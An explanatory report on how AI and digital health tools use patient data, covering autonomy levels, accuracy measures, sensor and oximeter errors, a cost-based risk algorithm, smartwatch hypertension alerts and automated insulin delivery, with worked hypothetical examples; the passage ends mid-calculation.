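# AI-Assisted Healthcare and Health Data Collection: Risks to Patient Safety and Privacy

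## How AI systems use health data to run care

In healthcare, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means software that turns patient data into something a person or machine can act on, such as a risk score, an alarm, a draft note or a dose. Developers usually build it by training a model on earlier patients' records, and they need a steady supply of new records to check that it still works. A wrong or badly used output can injure patients, and their data can reach people they would never have given it to.

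E-health means health services that digital records, networks and software deliver or support, such as an electronic prescription sent from a family doctor to a pharmacy. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a broader definition in 2005, which covers any secure and cost-effective use of digital technology for health, including disease surveillance, education and research, according to *EHEALTH*, a page from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunication agency. M-health, or mobile health, runs on phones, wearables and other mobile devices. WHO's *Call to Action on Global eHealth Evaluation* (2011) classifies it as part of e-health, alongside telemedicine. One example is a phone app that displays readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that estimates blood glucose every few minutes.

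Decision support software gives a clinician or patient a score, alarm or recommendation and leaves them to decide what to do. Many hospitals use it to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A closed-loop system measures the patient, computes a treatment and delivers it, then measures again, without a person approving each step. Automated insulin delivery works this way, using a glucose monitor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump. A closed-loop system that runs from a phone is also m-health.

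### One patient's data, from measurement to new record

European breast cancer screening programmes read every mammogram twice, although around 97% are normal and radiologists are in short supply. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark for software that reports clearly normal screening images by itself, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Medical devices need this mark to be sold in the European Union.

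An X-ray machine takes images of a patient, and the clinic stores them with her age and earlier results. The software then scores how suspicious the images look and compares the score with the site's operating point, the cut-off between "clearly normal" and everything else. If the score is below the cut-off, the software issues the report and no radiologist reads the images. If it is above, at least one radiologist reads them and decides whether to call her back for more tests.

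Either way, the result becomes a new record that people and software will use again. The radiologist at the patient's next screening may consult it, so a mistaken "normal" can mislead someone years later. The result also enters ATMON, Vara's monitoring system, which tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates and changes in its X-ray equipment. When these go outside their limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara has tracked every case from its clinical use since 2019.

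### Degrees of independence

How much a clinician can still change depends on where in this chain the software hands over to them. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the billing codes US doctors use, has a scale for this in *CPT Appendix S*, which its code panel revised in May 2026. The scale divides software into assistive, augmentative and three levels of autonomous. The same range can be described in four plain degrees.

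| Degree | What happens | Nearest AMA category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Software supplies data or a score; a clinician interprets it | Assistive or augmentative | A mark on a suspicious area of a mammogram |
| Recommends | Software proposes a diagnosis or treatment; a clinician accepts or rejects it | Autonomous, level I | Advice to start a particular drug |
| Acts unless stopped | Software announces an action and leaves time to cancel it | Autonomous, level II | A dose change that takes effect unless a doctor responds to an alert |
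| Acts alone | Software starts the action; a clinician reviews the results and can intervene | Autonomous, level III | Automated insulin delivery |

On this scale, a program counts as autonomous even if it only recommends a diagnosis, because it reaches its conclusion without a doctor's help. At level II of autonomy, the doctor can cancel the program's action before it happens, while at level III treatment is already under way and the doctor judges it over several rounds. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants for billing codes had the most trouble telling apart the two lowest categories, assistive and augmentative. In response, the panel requires augmentative software to produce a number or category different in kind from its input, such as a risk index rather than an average of the patient's readings.

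In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR to examine retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease with no clinician interpreting the result. It is still difficult to show that software proven at one level of autonomy is safe at the next. Vara, which makes breast-screening software, cites PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites, as the basis for its software. Radiologists who worked with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the control group, and recalled slightly fewer women. But The Next Web pointed out that PRAIM never tested the software reporting alone. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the choice of cases may explain part of the gain.

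### Four measures of performance

Evaluators judge an output by comparing it with what later proved true. A flagged patient who has the condition is a true positive (TP), and one who does not is a false positive (FP). An unflagged patient who has the condition is a false negative (FN), and one who does not is a true negative (TN). Three of the standard measures are ratios of these counts.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags: TP ÷ (TP + FN).
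- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged: TN ÷ (TN + FP).
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: TP ÷ (TP + FP).
- AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it: P(score with condition > score without), counting a tie as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

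To estimate how many of its alarms will be false, a hospital needs to know how common the condition is among its patients, as well as the manufacturer's figures for sensitivity and specificity. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have the condition, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 27 of the 30 and also 97 of the 970 patients without it. Its positive predictive value is 27 ÷ 124, or about 22%, so nearly four in five alarms are false. In a ward where 300 of 1,000 patients have the condition, the same software flags 270 of them and 70 patients without it, for a positive predictive value of about 79%.

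AUROC also doesn't show how many alarms nurses will receive. A value of 0.80 means that, given one ill patient and one without the condition, the model gives the ill patient the higher score 80% of the time. The number of alarms depends on the cut-off, and lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Which error matters most depends partly on how independently the system works. False positives wear out staff who must answer alarms, whereas false negatives are the dangerous error in autonomous screening because nobody looks at the image again. Accuracy would hide those false negatives, since a program that called every mammogram normal would be right about 97% of the time but find no cancer.

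### How many devices, and how few outcome studies

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page listed 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiovascular medicine for 154. None uses generative AI, which produces new text or images.

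The figure undercounts the AI in daily use. The FDA does not present its list as comprehensive, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US law also excludes much software from the definition of "device": patient records, administrative tools, general wellness products, and decision support whose basis a professional can review independently.

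There is little evidence about how the AI devices that regulators have authorised affect patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and the medical literature for every device that had FDA clearance by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. This search would miss trials that companies neither registered nor published, but it would have to miss a great many to change this conclusion.

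### The path from weakness to harm

People can catch an error or make it worse at several points between an AI system's score and the patient's outcome. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) divide this path into five stages in *From model failure to system harm*.

1. Upstream weakness: developers choose the wrong target, a sensor measures badly, the data leaves out some patients, or an update changes the software.
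2. AI behaviour: the system misclassifies, omits something, shows false confidence or gives unsafe advice.
3. Human response: clinicians accept the output, question it, check it, delay or ignore it.
4. Effect on care: tests, treatment, referrals, discharge or the allocation of resources change.
5. Harm: the patient suffers injury, delay, unequal access or a loss of privacy, or staff carry so much extra work that care gets worse.

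Real events can skip stages, repeat them or branch. The paper attaches a checkpoint to each stage, from validating the data at the start to reporting incidents at the end, so that an organisation can ask where a fault got through and who was responsible for that point.

An error by an AI model does not always injure a patient. Agweyu and colleagues (2026) studied 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics where clinicians used decision support from a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise and write in ordinary language. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient encounters and judged the advice actively harmful in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Of those 115 recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. In another 118 encounters, the system fully removed a risk that was already present. The same group then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and found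 no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse event that they linked to the system. However, 14 days is a short time, and a trial of that size can miss rare injuries.

A correct output can still cause harm. If a clinic's specialists can see 20 new patients a week and software correctly identifies 40 who need them, the queue grows by 20 every week, and patients who would once have had a prompt appointment wait longer. An evaluation that measured only sensitivity and specificity would still rate the software a success. Repeating alerts does similar damage, because clinicians accept fewer of them the more often they see them.

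Sebin and Karaman Sebin chose literature to illustrate the path rather than searching systematically, and nobody has yet tested whether the checkpoints prevent injuries. The last stage is the hardest to measure. Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning and found that 16% of the reports described harm and 4% described near misses. These percentages are not injury rates, because the reports do not show how many patients the devices were used on without incident.

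### Why collection is systematic

These AI systems need more data than a clinic would keep for a single visit. Treatment requires the patient's history, and training requires thousands of past cases with known outcomes. Monitoring requires a continuous stream of data, because performance can shift when a site buys new X-ray equipment or a programme admits a new age group. Billing assigns a code to each service, and the AMA has accepted 43 codes for AI services, in fields that include cardiology and insulin dosing. Most of these services start with a temporary code, which is meant partly to gather data on use and outcomes, so their billing records also serve as research data. Any use of data other than the care for which a clinic collected it is a secondary use.

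Safety work also increases the amount of data collected. The incident report that Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose would record the software version, the state of the input, the output, the clinician's response, the severity of the event and the patient's subgroup. Each field helps investigators find the cause of an accident but also makes the file more revealing to anyone who obtains it without permission.

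The same dataset can put both patient safety and privacy at risk. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that used past spending to estimate medical need and found that it consistently underestimated how ill Black patients were. Spending records are also sensitive, since an itemised bill can disclose a diagnosis. Ngoc Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found both problems in a single experiment that tested language models on antibiotic prescribing. The quality of the prescriptions varied, and models repeated personal information from the prompts.

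## Errors in sensor readings and medical records

A program that scores a patient or sets a dose often has no second measurement to check against the first. Wrong data can reach it when a sensor breaks or works less well on some people than on others, when a test is missing for a reason related to the patient's health, or when developers choose a measurement that only roughly tracks what they want to know. The numbers usually look normal in these cases, so a mistake can go unnoticed for months.

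### A faulty glucose sensor

On 24 November 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care wrote to customers about some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that showed glucose levels lower than the real ones. People wear these continuous glucose monitors on the arm and read them on a phone or handheld reader. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026. The FDA made it a Class I recall, its most serious category, for devices that may cause serious injury or death. HealthDay (2025) put the number of suspect sensors at about 3 million and reported that about 60 of the injuries known by early December, and none of the deaths, happened in the United States. Abbott traced the fault to a single production line, according to MedBound Times' *FDA Warns*.

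In a hypothetical case, a man with type 1 diabetes has a glucose level of 220 mg/dL after lunch, which is too high, but his sensor shows 65, which is low enough to need treatment. The low-glucose alarm sounds. He drinks fruit juice, as people with diabetes learn to do, which raises his glucose further. He also skips his next insulin dose, because insulin lowers glucose. A later reading is also low, so he does the same again. The high-glucose alarm does not sound because it relies on the same faulty readings. After many hours without enough insulin, his body breaks down fat for energy and releases acids called ketones, which can build up to fatal levels.

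Each of his decisions would have been right if the reading had been accurate. Abbott sells these sensors as a replacement for ordinary blood glucose tests, so wearers have little reason to check a reading with a finger prick. In its letter, the company told patients to use a blood glucose meter when readings did not match their symptoms or expectations. That advice works only if the wearer notices a mismatch, and high glucose can cause little more than thirst and tiredness at first. Where the sensor feeds an automated insulin pump, the algorithm can cut the insulin without any decision by the wearer.

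The injury count may be too high or too low. People with diabetes fall ill from high glucose for many other reasons, so some of the 860 injuries may have had nothing to do with the sensor, while other people who became ill may never have suspected it. An earlier FDA recall of Libre 3 sensors involved the opposite error: a small number gave false high readings, which could lead a wearer to take too much insulin and lose consciousness from low blood sugar. That recall listed two injuries and no deaths.

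### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter can work as designed and still give less accurate readings for patients with darker skin. The device clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. It uses the amount of each that gets through to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, also absorbs some of the light. A hospital has to analyse blood from an artery to find the true saturation.

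In a study published in 2020, University of Michigan researchers compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from hospital patients. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%, the blood sample showed a true level below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin tone.

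In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had supplied to Covid patients at home in England. They measured skin tone directly with an instrument that records how skin reflects light. The 903 participants were on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, where staff could take arterial samples, and they provided 11,018 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings. At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin.

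Oximeters read about one percentage point higher on dark skin than on light skin, and this gap had large effects near a cut-off. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at 94% or below, so Martin and colleagues counted how often an oximeter showed more than 94% when the true level was 92% or lower. Depending on the device, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Each device missed low oxygen between 2.3 and 7.1 times as often in patients with dark skin. Because their readings ran higher, these patients also had fewer false alarms. The choice of device also mattered a great deal. The worst device for light skin missed a larger share of cases in that group than the best device for dark skin missed in the other. The gap may be smaller at home, because poor circulation in the fingers, which is common in severely ill patients, worsens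 the bias.

Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found a similar problem in sleep studies, according to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). Clinics often count a breathing disturbance towards the severity of sleep apnoea only if oxygen saturation drops by a set amount, commonly 4%. In two large groups of participants, the share of disturbances that met the 4% criterion was 20% and 21% lower in Black people than in white people. Scoring by heart rate showed no comparable gap. The heart-rate score was also associated with cardiovascular events or death in Black participants, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association with them. These results suggest that the oxygen measurement causes the gap, but they do not prove that skin pigment is responsible. An AI model trained to predict oxygen-based severity would reproduce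 the undercount and would appear accurate when tested against the same scores.

Regulators have moved slowly. The FDA recommended in 2013 that makers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. A Johns Hopkins study of the FDA's clearance documents, as reported by the trade magazine Sleep Review, found that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some makers may have tested on a range of skin tones without mentioning it in the summary.

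In January 2025 the FDA published a stricter draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which is also non-binding. It recommends testing devices on at least 150 people and measuring their skin tone in two ways. Under the draft, makers whose devices pass could put a prominent statement on the label. The draft is still not final. In October 2026 it was on the agency's second-tier list for the coming year, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

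Martin and colleagues argue that even the draft is too lenient. It would accept a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, and that is the top of the range they found in devices that missed many cases of low oxygen. They are more critical of the international standard, which requires readings from only ten people, has no rule about skin tone and judges accuracy by a single number, the root mean square error:

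A<sub>RMS</sub> = √(bias² + random error²)

A pulse oximeter's A<sub>RMS</sub> combines its bias and its random error, and random error usually contributes more. If a device's random error is 2.5 points and it has no bias, its A<sub>RMS</sub> is 2.5. If it also reads one point too high for everyone with dark skin, A<sub>RMS</sub> for that group rises only to about 2.7. A device can therefore meet an A<sub>RMS</sub> limit while missing far more low oxygen levels in one group than in another.

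Better hardware might remove most of the skin-tone bias in pulse oximeters. Ordinary oximeters use light-emitting diodes, which give off a spread of wavelengths, and melanin changes the mix that reaches the sensor. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* estimates that commercial oximeters leave Black patients with 2.1 times the risk of low oxygen going undetected, and proposes using light of a single wavelength instead. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* describes a small clinical trial in which a laser prototype showed almost no difference by skin tone. The FDA has not approved the prototype for clinical use.

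### What a missing test reveals

Medical records contain many gaps. To prepare the records for a model, developers usually cut each patient's stay into equal periods. For example, *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* divides the stays of 105,198 patients into 870,869 twelve-hour blocks. If nobody ran a test during a block, its value is missing, and most models need a substitute value.

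The right way to fill a gap in a medical record depends on why the data is missing. Some gaps have nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory technician forgets to record a result. But *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* explains that clinicians measure more often when a value is abnormal or when they expect it to be. If a doctor skips a blood test because a patient looks well, software that fills the gap with the average result from tested patients will make the healthy patient look sicker.

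The decision to order a test can give a model information that the result does not. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) cites research in which, for many laboratory tests, the timing of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested this idea with a hospital early warning score. A model that used five vital signs and the patient's age had an AUROC of 0.831. Adding a yes-or-no item for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised the AUROC to 0.849.

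A model trained on medical records can learn when one hospital's staff order tests, and that pattern may not hold elsewhere. Suppose that Hospital A measures lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, only when a nurse suspects sepsis. It tests 100 of its 1,000 patients, and sepsis develops in 20 of those tested and 9 of the other 900. A model trained there could give anyone with a lactate order a 20% risk of sepsis. Hospital B has 1,000 equally ill patients, 29 of whom will develop sepsis, but it measures lactate in everyone on admission. The model would give every patient there a 20% risk and predict 200 cases instead of 29. At a hospital that rarely tests at night, the model would underestimate the risk for very ill patients who were not tested.

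A change of rules within one hospital can also harm a model's performance. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* gives the example of nurses whose managers begin to judge them by whether they tick a box for routine checks. Soon every patient has a tick, and the ticks no longer show which patients worried the nurses. Changes like this are one cause of drift, a shift in a model's performance after its release.

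A missing test can also mean that a patient rarely sees a doctor. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* notes that people who use stimulants often have fragmented care, so a missing cholesterol test may reflect lost contact with clinics rather than a low risk of heart disease. The model's developers left out cholesterol, long-term blood sugar and kidney function, and relied on information they expected any clinic or emergency department to have. The model has less detail about each patient but is easier to use at other sites.

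It is still unclear how much accuracy models lose in this way when they move between hospitals. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* lists this as a question for future research. In its test on predicting bloodstream infections from catheters, three methods performed about equally well with or without information on which values were missing. If a hospital gains so little from this information, it has good reason to leave it out of a model it plans to share.

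### Cost in place of illness

A model trained on complete and accurate records can still mislead if its developers train it to predict the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial, spending-based algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues. US health systems used it to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital referred other patients above the 55th to their own doctors for a decision.

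The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how sick the patient was, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a check against actual spending would have found no fault.

The researchers compared the scores with patients' health. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care and perhaps because doctors treated them differently. As a result, the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among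 those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer checked the original finding on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

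Changing the target changed the result, which is unusually strong evidence about the cause. The researchers did not follow anyone under the new index, so it is not known from this work whether it improved patients' health. Counting diagnoses can also still make patients who seldom see a doctor look healthier than they are, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it.

### Warnings from a smartwatch

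Consumer wearables make similar errors, and their users may have no clinician to check a reading. In September 2025 Apple added a warning for possible high blood pressure to its watches. The watch's optical sensor shines light into the skin to track changes in blood volume. It records for 60 seconds about every two hours, according to Sensible Medicine's *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, and an algorithm checks each 30-day period for signs of high blood pressure. The watch never displays a blood pressure reading. Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025) states that the feature is for people aged 22 or over who have no diagnosis of high blood pressure and are not pregnant.

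Apple tested it on more than 2,000 people against home blood pressure readings. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) gives the results in *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* as a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. The watch therefore warned about two in five of the people who had high blood pressure without knowing it, and it wrongly warned 7.7% of those who did not have it. Among 10,000 users with normal blood pressure, that means:

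10,000 × (1 − 0.923) = 770 false warnings

This figure covers one 30-day period. If the same people set off false warnings every month, the total over a year would stay at 770. If each person's chance of a false warning were independent from month to month, about 6,200 of the 10,000 would get at least one in twelve months. The real number should fall between the two.

The share of warnings that are correct varies with the wearers' age and other factors (University of Utah Health, 2026). The table applies Apple's figures to three hypothetical groups of 10,000 users.

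| Users with undiagnosed high blood pressure | Correct warnings | False warnings | Cases missed | Chance that a warning is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 412 | 693 | 588 | 37% |
| 20% | 824 | 616 | 1,176 | 57% |
| 40% | 1,648 | 462 | 2,352 | 78% |

A false warning usually does modest harm, because Apple advises wearers who get an alert to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then see a doctor. A missed case could do more harm, because high blood pressure rarely causes symptoms and a user may take the absence of a warning as a sign of health. In a group where 20% of people have high blood pressure, a user who gets no warning still has a 14% chance of having it.

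These figures describe the 2025 version. Apple may improve the feature in its next watch software, according to *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better* (Christoffel, 2026). Other watches may be much less accurate. *A Smartwatch or Just a Watch?* (López-Ortiz, García-Chico et al., 2025) compared a low-cost model, the KC08, with reference devices on 100 people. The KC08's readings for blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen saturation all differed significantly from theirs. The KC08 also gives the wearer an actual blood pressure figure, so a wrong number could lead someone to skip a dose of blood pressure medicine.

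## Automatic insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they have to supply it day and night. Too much insulin lowers blood glucose until the person becomes confused or loses consciousness, sometimes within an hour or two. Too little lets glucose rise and, after many hours, leads to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids that was also a risk for people wearing the faulty FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors. Automated insulin delivery adjusts the dose every few minutes to keep glucose in a target range, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL. It is the clearest working example of a closed loop in medicine, because people use it at home around the clock and randomised trials have compared it with ordinary treatment.

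Most current systems are hybrids. Edris, Mohamad and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, explain that the wearer still counts the carbohydrate in each meal so that the pump can give a mealtime dose. The algorithm handles background insulin and corrections between meals and overnight. Some earlier pumps displayed the sensor's readings and left every dose to the wearer. Others could pause insulin when they predicted low glucose but could not add any when glucose was high.

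### One five-minute cycle

The steps below follow a hypothetical woman whose glucose falls 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin and whose system aims for 110 mg/dL. The arithmetic is much simpler than a commercial algorithm's. Step 4 uses the limits set for a simulated system in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

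1. Reading: the sensor sends a value of 190 mg/dL, and the software stores it with earlier readings and doses.
2. Forecast: her glucose is rising by 1 mg/dL a minute, which would take it to 220 in half an hour. One unit from an earlier dose has still to act and will lower it by 50, so the forecast is 170.
3. Dose calculation: bringing 170 down to 110 takes (170 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.2 units.
4. Limits: the software allows no more than 3.0 units in a cycle and no more than 0.75 units of change from the previous cycle. She received nothing last time, so it cuts the dose to 0.75.
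5. Delivery: the pump pushes 0.75 units under her skin and records the dose.
6. Next reading: five minutes later a new value arrives and the calculation starts again.

The wearer does nothing at any of these steps. She may be asleep.

### Sensor delay and slow insulin

A glucose sensor sits in the fluid between cells, so a change in blood glucose takes several minutes to reach it. Insulin delivered under the skin acts much more slowly, with its strongest effect about 60 minutes after the dose. The system therefore doses from slightly old readings, and the full effect of each dose takes an hour or more to appear. If it gives too much insulin, it cannot remove the excess and can only give less from then on, while the wearer eats sugar.

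A controller that ignored the delay would be dangerous. Suppose a man's glucose is 210 mg/dL and he needs 2 units of insulin to bring it down to 110. Five minutes after the dose his glucose has hardly moved, so a controller that used only the current reading would give another 2 units. If it repeated this every five minutes, within half an hour it would have given seven doses, or 14 units, enough to lower his glucose by 700 mg/dL. Real systems avoid this by subtracting the insulin that is still acting from each new dose, as in step 2 above.

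Automatic dosing systems can account only for insulin that the pump delivered. In *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology*, the manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care tells wearers not to inject or inhale insulin while using the pump, because the system may then deliver too much and cause severe low glucose.

Meals cause a similar problem when the wearer forgets to enter them. Zhang and colleagues gave virtual patients a meal containing 90 grams of carbohydrate without telling the controller. Glucose peaked at 324 mg/dL and took 196 minutes to fall below 180. Time below 70 mg/dL also rose from 3.8% to 6.9%, probably because the controller responded to the peak with insulin that kept working after the body had absorbed the meal.

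### Model predictive control

Model predictive control is a widely used method for handling these delays. The software generates many possible sequences of doses, forecasts the glucose that each would produce, and gives each sequence a cost. In the system that Zhang and colleagues simulated, a sequence covers the next hour in twelve five-minute steps. The basic cost is the sum, over those steps, of four penalties:

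α<sub>low</sub> · max(70 − ĝ<sub>t</sub>, 0)² + α<sub>high</sub> · max(ĝ<sub>t</sub> − 180, 0)² + α<sub>dose</sub> · a<sub>t</sub>² + α<sub>change</sub> · (a<sub>t</sub> − a<sub>t−1</sub>)²

Here ĝ<sub>t</sub> is the forecast glucose at step t, a<sub>t</sub> is the dose at that step, and the α values are weights that the developers choose. The first term penalises forecasts below 70 mg/dL and the second penalises forecasts above 180, so forecasts within that range add no penalty. The third term penalises large doses, and the fourth penalises abrupt changes between consecutive doses. Because the deviations are squared, a forecast 20 mg/dL outside the range is penalised four times as much as one 10 mg/dL outside it.

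Developers give low glucose a larger weight than high glucose because low glucose can injure someone sooner. With hypothetical weights of 10 for low and 1 for high, a target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and dose penalties left aside, a step with a forecast of 200 mg/dL has a penalty of 20² = 400. A forecast of 62 has a penalty of 10 × 8² = 640, although it is only 8 mg/dL outside the range. A plan that kept glucose at 170 would have no penalty, so the algorithm would choose it.

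The pump delivers only the first dose of the chosen plan. Five minutes later the software takes a new reading and searches again, using the rest of the old plan as a starting point. If the wearer has gone for a run in the meantime, the new plan can allow for the fall in glucose. Frequent replanning corrects many bad forecasts, but only if the new readings are right, and it cannot remove insulin already under the skin.

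The weights are also only preferences. A heavy penalty on low glucose makes the software avoid doses that it forecasts will cause low glucose, but if the forecast is wrong, the software applies the penalty to the wrong glucose value.

### Trials in people

*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (Jendle, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared automated pumps with daily injections for six months. The trial assigned 129 people to the pump and 123 to injections at 32 centres in North America, Europe and New Zealand. Assignment was random, except that all children aged 2 to 6 received the pump. The pumps, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G and 770G, are older models that do not use model predictive control. Their algorithm sets the background insulin dose based on the gap between glucose and a target, how long that gap has lasted and how fast glucose is changing.

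The researchers grouped participants by their starting HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months. Among people who started above 8%, HbA1c fell from 9.1% to 7.7% with the pump and from 8.9% to 8.2% with injections. After filling in missing results with statistical estimates, the researchers put the pump's advantage at 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.1). Among those who started at 8% or below, HbA1c improved little with the pump, but time spent with low glucose was shorter. By the end, pump users were below 70 mg/dL 2.8% of the time, compared with 7.5% for people using injections, a difference of more than an hour a day.

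One person in the pump group developed ketoacidosis, and two in the injection group had severe low glucose, meaning they needed someone else's help to recover. (The paper's abstract swaps these two kinds of event, but its results and discussion sections both match this version.) These numbers are far too small to compare safety. The pump group had no severe lows in about 55 person-years of use, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.5 per 100 person-years, higher than the 3.5 observed in the injection group.

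Some people in the injection group had no continuous glucose monitor, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing the readings rather than from automatic dosing. Adverse events led four people to leave the pump group and none to leave the injection group. Medtronic employees co-wrote the paper.

The ten randomised trials that Edris and colleagues reviewed, published between 2020 and 2023 with 888 children and adolescents in total, give a better idea of what automation adds. In three of the larger trials, both groups used glucose sensors, and the automated group spent 8.7 to 12.4 percentage points more of the day (about two to three hours) between 70 and 180 mg/dL. One small German trial made a stricter comparison, with pumps that could already pause insulin automatically. Full automation increased time in that range by 6 percentage points for preschool children and 14 for older ones.

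Severe events were rare, and neither group clearly had fewer. A six-month trial recorded four episodes of severe low blood glucose with automated delivery and three without, and both of its cases of ketoacidosis were in the automated group. A two-year trial recorded three episodes of severe low blood glucose with automation and one without. The trial investigators attributed the ketoacidosis cases to failures of the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body, or to wearers not using the system as intended, and none attributed them to the algorithm. This is reassuring about the software but less so about the whole system, since a child whose tube has come loose gets no insulin even if the algorithm calculates the right dose. In the youngest group, aged 2 to under 6, 60% of children on automated delivery had an adverse event, against 32% on standard care, mostly high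 glucose from infusion-set problems.

How much the algorithm can help also depends on the hardware. In the six-month trial, two sets of equipment ran the same Cambridge algorithm. Children with the less usable equipment kept the loop running a median of 40% of the time, compared with 93% for those with the phone-based version. The review did not pool the results or test whether more use caused more benefit.

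There is less evidence for type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) combined nine trials with 714 adults. Automated delivery raised time in range by 18 percentage points and did not increase time below 70 mg/dL. The trials recorded only two severe lows, both in people using automated systems, and no ketoacidosis. The researchers rated the certainty of the time-in-range result as low.

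Together, the trials provide strong evidence that automated delivery improves glucose control over months, but little evidence about rare software faults. A defect that injures one user in a thousand would probably not appear in any of them, and a software update can introduce new defects after a trial ends.

### A trend misread across a gap

Sensors often lose contact with pumps, for example when the wearer lies on one of them. The software then has to estimate how glucose changed while no readings arrived.

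Take a hypothetical man whose readings stop for 20 minutes. His glucose was 260 mg/dL before the gap and is 200 after it, so it is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute. If that continues for half an hour:

200 − (3 × 30) = 110 mg/dL

He is heading for his target of 110 and needs no extra insulin. Software that calculated the trend as flat would forecast 200 instead. At 50 mg/dL per unit, it would give:

(200 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units

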